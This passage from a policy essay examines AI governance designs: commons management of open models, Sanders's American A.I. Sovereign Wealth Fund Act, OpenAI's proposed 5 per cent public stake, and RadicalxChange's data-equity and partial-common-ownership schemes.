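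After a model is published, people can still belong to the group that maintains it, runs it on shared computers and plans the next version. Expulsion from that group would matter to someone who could not run the model alone. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the risk of misuse from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Expulsion would affect these attackers least, because they could run the model without the group.

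### Nested bodies and graduated sanctions

Commons scholars can fairly answer that this objection rests on confusing a commons with open access. A commons does not have to publish its models' weights. Its members could keep a dangerous model on their own servers, offer outsiders a weaker one and set conditions for anyone who wanted more.

They could also use penalties short of expulsion. Someone who took too many hours might get a warning, then a smaller allowance, then a suspension. Someone who attacked a hospital would lose access immediately. This is consistent with Ostrom's fifth principle, under which the penalty depends on the seriousness of the offence. Small penalties would also limit the harm from mistakes. If the monitors wrongly suspected a security tester, the tester might lose one tool for a day instead of access to the whole model.

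Larger bodies could deal with risks that a local group might ignore. The group could divide its own processor hours, while a federation of such groups tested models and shared the names of expelled users. A national or international body could set limits on dangerous capabilities, and local groups could not relax those limits. Stern accepts that higher authorities may have to restrict local users who can leave others to bear the harm from their actions. He also wants monitors to be independent of the users, and people affected by the risks to help make the rules. Hospitals could then have a say in how a commons handled hacking tools, even if they never used its model.

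This is a good answer for a model on shared servers but a much weaker one for a model that people have already downloaded, because the federation could then withhold only future benefits, such as processor hours or the next version. Stern points out that bad publicity can influence even large companies without any legal penalty. It might persuade a well-known cloud provider to stop hosting a dangerous copy, but an anonymous attacker has no reputation to lose.

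Keeping the weights private would also make the commons less public. Anyone with a paid account can use Claude Fable, while a closed commons might exclude everyone but its thousand members. Those members would have more secure access than Anthropic's customers, because they would set the rules for revoking it. But they would first need a frontier model, and Ostrom's principles give a developer that already owns one no reason to share control of it.

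## Proposals for public shares in AI companies

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf. OpenAI and the Trump administration have discussed smaller stakes. People call all these plans public ownership, a phrase that can mean a share of a company's profits, a vote on its decisions or a right to use its products.

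### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, which covers AI data centres, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, and "AI services". The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training methods improve.

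Sanders talks mostly about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the definition is much broader. Nvidia would qualify because of its chips, and a landlord that rents out large data centres could qualify even if it has never trained a model. A firm that hosts another developer's open-weight model might count as distributing it. Apertus is below the threshold.

Sanders's bill would give a covered company with other businesses 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) points out that this would disrupt Musk's merger of xAI into SpaceX. The bill would also bar covered AI companies from sharing directors with organisations that aren't covered. Read literally, that rule would end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its foundation.

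### A tax paid in new shares

Companies would pay the tax once, in newly issued shares. If a company has N shares and the fund must end up with a fraction f of the total, the company has to issue

N × f ÷ (1 − f)

new shares. For f = 0.5 this is simply N, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but somebody who had owned 10 per cent of the company would now own 5 per cent. Whenever the company issued more shares later, including to its own staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. If it underpaid, the target would rise to 60 per cent, or 150 million new shares in this example.

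Sanders told reporters that Americans could not lose money on the plan, saying, "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The fund could not lose money because it would not pay for its shares, but Americans who already own AI shares through a pension could, because their stake would halve.

### What half the votes could do

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own shares in a covered company or have worked for one in the previous two years.

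No more than four of the seven seats could go to members of one party. But the president would have to choose from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who usually belong to the largest party in their chambers. For five of the seats, the two leaders would have to consult senior committee members from both parties.

In his New York Times article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill more vaguely directs the commission to install as many directors as its shares entitle it to, and exactly half the votes is only enough for a tie. The commission could block a merger that needed a majority of shareholders, but it couldn't approve one alone. Executives and directors, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model or cut off a customer, so the commission's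 influence over those decisions would depend on how many directors it could elect.

The bill could lead to tied votes in elections to Anthropic's board. The company's trust elects most of the board with a single Class T share. The bill taxes each class of shares separately and overrides a company's own rules, so Anthropic would apparently have to give the fund a second Class T share. The trustees and the commission would then have one vote each, and the bill has no procedure for breaking a tie.

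The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among covered AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Their public duty would be much stronger than that of a public benefit corporation's directors, but it would not include access for users. Fair competition comes closest, but it protects only companies that the bill covers, and Windsurf would have been too small to qualify when it lost access to Claude.

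### Where $1,000 a person would come from

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's worth "at current valuations" and says that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. With a population of about 342 million, the sum works:

0.05 × $7,000,000,000,000 = $350,000,000,000

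$350,000,000,000 ÷ 342,000,000 ≈ $1,023

Finding the $350 billion in cash would be harder. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a class, and the fund would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

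Some AI companies have no profits to distribute. A March funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so the fund's half would be worth $426 billion and would have to yield $21.3 billion a year. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Chip makers could pay more, but probably not enough to make up for the other companies. When reporters asked what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens," according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026). The commission could sell shares, but each sale would reduce its votes.

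The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would still have to pass a law to spend the money and could spend all of it on hospitals, so the bill does not guarantee anyone a direct payment.

The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies as highly as before. Investors might value them less once a commission held half the votes and its directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

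BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill, S. 4825, and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. According to The Next Web, Sanders did not expect it to pass and wanted to make the issue part of the midterm elections.

### OpenAI's 5 per cent and Trump's "partnership"

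Two months earlier, in April, OpenAI had published its own proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI produces. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his plan. The two men met in June. Altman agreed that the public should own some equity but would not support 50 per cent.

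On July 2 the Financial Times reported a proposed stake of 5 per cent. Every leading American developer would give that share of its stock to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of that a year, each person would get about $6.

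Sanders dismissed a different offer, "5% of our profits", as inadequate. A company that loses money has no profits to share, even though 5 per cent of its stock can be worth billions.

President Trump said on June 5 that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public". He had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported that none existed by June 2026. Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a government scheme of investment accounts for children. The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would vote the shares.

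The 5 per cent offer became public while OpenAI was waiting to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Altman was interested in a public fund before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so the offer can't have been only a political move. Even so, a government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from the releases it was supposed to review.

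### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders's case for public ownership rests on where AI models come from. It has three premises:

1. AI models get their value from humanity's collective knowledge: its books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and conversations.
2. This knowledge is a public resource.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
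4. Therefore the public should share in the wealth that AI generates.

The first premise is partly true, and Sanders quotes Altman saying something similar. But data can't fully explain the companies' value, because Apertus draws on much the same knowledge and nobody values it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Chips, engineers and investors' money also contribute. The premise supports giving the public some of the wealth, but Sanders offers no calculation showing that the share should be half.

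The second premise is the weakest. Sanders compares knowledge to oil, but a novel usually belongs to the novelist. The bill says that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and scientists. If so, the companies owe those people first, and sending a cheque to every American is an odd way to repay them. Sanders could reply that much of the value comes from material that no individual can sensibly claim, such as old books and billions of ordinary conversations, and that this material naturally belongs to the public. That is a good reply, but the writers, artists and scientists would still have a claim of their own.

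Most people would accept the third premise, since governments already share private wealth through taxes. It is harder to decide who "the public" is. People around the world supplied the knowledge, but only Americans would get the money, so a journalist in Nairobi whose articles helped train Claude would receive nothing.

Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies a payment, not a vote. Sanders bases the vote on a separate claim, that workers, parents, teachers and others whose lives AI will change should help decide its future. Crowcroft and colleagues start from almost the same premise about shared knowledge and conclude that people have a right to use AI. That conclusion seems at least as natural as Sanders's, because people who contributed to that knowledge might reasonably ask to use what was built from it before asking for dividends.

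### Shares for the people whose work trained the models

RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of ownership, wants to pay data contributors directly. Its *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) takes the idea from a 2021 internal Anthropic memo, which became public as an exhibit in a copyright lawsuit. The memo suggested treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people who supplied the data own equity in proportion to their contribution. Amodei wrote comments in the margin. Neither Anthropic nor any other developer has adopted the idea.

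According to RadicalxChange, a developer that gave away part of its model would be at a disadvantage against competitors who trained on the same material for free. Individual writers have almost no bargaining power, and antitrust law discourages them from negotiating together. A proposed antitrust exemption, or "safe harbor", would let groups of rights holders bargain jointly with developers and go to binding arbitration if the talks failed. American farmers have had a similar exemption since 1922, and the Trump administration's legislative framework for AI recommends one for rights holders.

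Developers object that nobody can calculate what each text is worth. RadicalxChange answers with a paper in which Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez argue that rough estimates for each kind of contributor would be enough. Developers already measure how a model improves as its training data grows, which indicates how much the data is worth in total. They also know the proportions in which they mixed different sources. If the data accounted for $1 billion of a model's value and news articles earned a 10 per cent share, news publishers and journalists would divide equity worth $100 million. They would still argue about how to divide it, but an arbitrator could use that figure.

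For the public as a whole, RadicalxChange considers a more radical design called partial common ownership:

1. A developer names a price for its most capable model.
2. It pays a yearly fee to a public fund, based on that price.
3. Anyone with the right to buy, perhaps only the government, can take the model at the named price.

With a fee of 5 per cent, a developer that valued its model at $10 billion would pay $500 million a year. If it declared only $2 billion, it would pay $100 million but might have to sell the model for a fifth of its value. Taiwan taxed land this way from 1954 to 1977, though only the state could buy the land.

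In a variation, a public trust would own the model permanently and license it to an operator that had passed a safety review. Another approved operator could take over the licence by paying the price the first had declared. RadicalxChange concedes a serious problem with this. The highest bidder is the operator who can make the most money from the model, and the public may not want a frontier system run to maximise profit. The trust would therefore have to limit what operators could do with the model.

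### Profits, votes and use

| Proposal | Share of profits | Vote on company decisions | Right to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of any dividends, which Congress would decide how to spend | Half the votes, which a commission would cast | None |
| OpenAI's April fund | A stake of unspecified size | None specified | None |
| The reported 5 per cent stake | 5 per cent of each developer that takes part | Not settled | None |
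| Trump's "partnership" | Not settled | Not settled | None announced |
| RadicalxChange's data equity | In proportion to each contribution | Joint bargaining over terms, but no specified vote | None |
| Partial common ownership | A yearly fee to a public fund | With a public trust, control over permitted uses | None for individuals |

The last column matters most to anyone worried about losing access. An airline's shareholders still have to buy tickets, and the airline can still refuse to carry them. Similarly, an American who received $1,023 from the fund could spend it on Claude, enough for about 42 of the $24 tasks described earlier, but Anthropic could still close the account.

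Votes might protect access indirectly, because the commission's directors could press Anthropic to publish firm grounds for refusing customers or to let someone outside the company hear appeals. But they could also press it to restrict its models. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and a director who had to promote worker welfare might vote against releasing a model that would replace many workers. Public ownership would change who controls access, but it might not make access more secure.

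Partial common ownership with a public trust is the only one of these designs that would take the model itself away from the developer. If an operator treated users badly, the trust could tighten its licence terms. Users would then depend on the trust, much as users of a public model depend on the government that runs it.

### The state as a shareholder

Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but think shares would defeat them. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government with a stake in AI companies would come to share the companies' interests. If Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia shares would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They think the fund has not made those companies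 greener and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

The bill partly addresses this by letting the commission's directors put public goals ahead of profit. But it doesn't change the incentives of voters and members of Congress. If a strict safety rule caused AI share prices to fall by a fifth, the yearly payment would fall by about $200 a person, and the politician who proposed the rule would have to explain the loss to voters.

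Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer taxing the companies and building a public option. Taxes have a milder version of the same problem. A government that taxed tokens or data centres' electricity would earn more when people used more AI, but it would not have directors on the companies' boards.

Other critics worry more about government control of the companies than about the companies' influence on government. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called the bill "straight up confiscation of property" and warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even small stakes are a "soft" form of nationalisation. He says officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which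 firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects them to do this worse than competing companies would. Like Schneier and Nathan Sanders, he would prefer taxes, though broad ones, or rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's point about competition is strongest against the 5 per cent plan if only some developers take part. Officials would then review models from two rival companies when the government owned part of only one. If the government held the same share of every developer, it would have less reason to favour one, but more reason to protect all of them from newcomers and free open-weight models.

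The fear of political control is reasonable, but shares are not the main source of the risk. Lutnick cut off every customer's access to Fable in June without owning any of Anthropic. A stake would add a less visible method, since a government that could influence a company's directors might not need to send a letter that a court or newspaper could examine.

Supporters of public shareholdings think talk of communism is a distraction. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article in The Nation, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) point out that public bodies own part or all of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and argue that this has meant fewer jobs moved abroad. The Trump administration had already made shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies. Its stake of about 10 per cent in Intel was worth five times what the government had paid.

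These examples show that public shareholding can coexist with a market economy, but they are weaker evidence about democracy. The Intel stake made money during a general boom in chip shares, and a profitable investment doesn't show that the public gained any influence over the company. Volkswagen also didn't need the government's agreement each time it launched a new car, whereas OpenAI in practice needed it to launch GPT-5.6.

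Wilkins and Tucker's better argument is about how governments acquire and use their shares. They criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with little or no public debate, and want the public to have a real say in how AI companies change work and public life. Sanders's bill addresses this concern much more fully than rival proposals. Its commission would have to publish, at least quarterly, every vote it cast. Nobody has said whether the government's 5 per cent of OpenAI would carry votes, or who would cast them.
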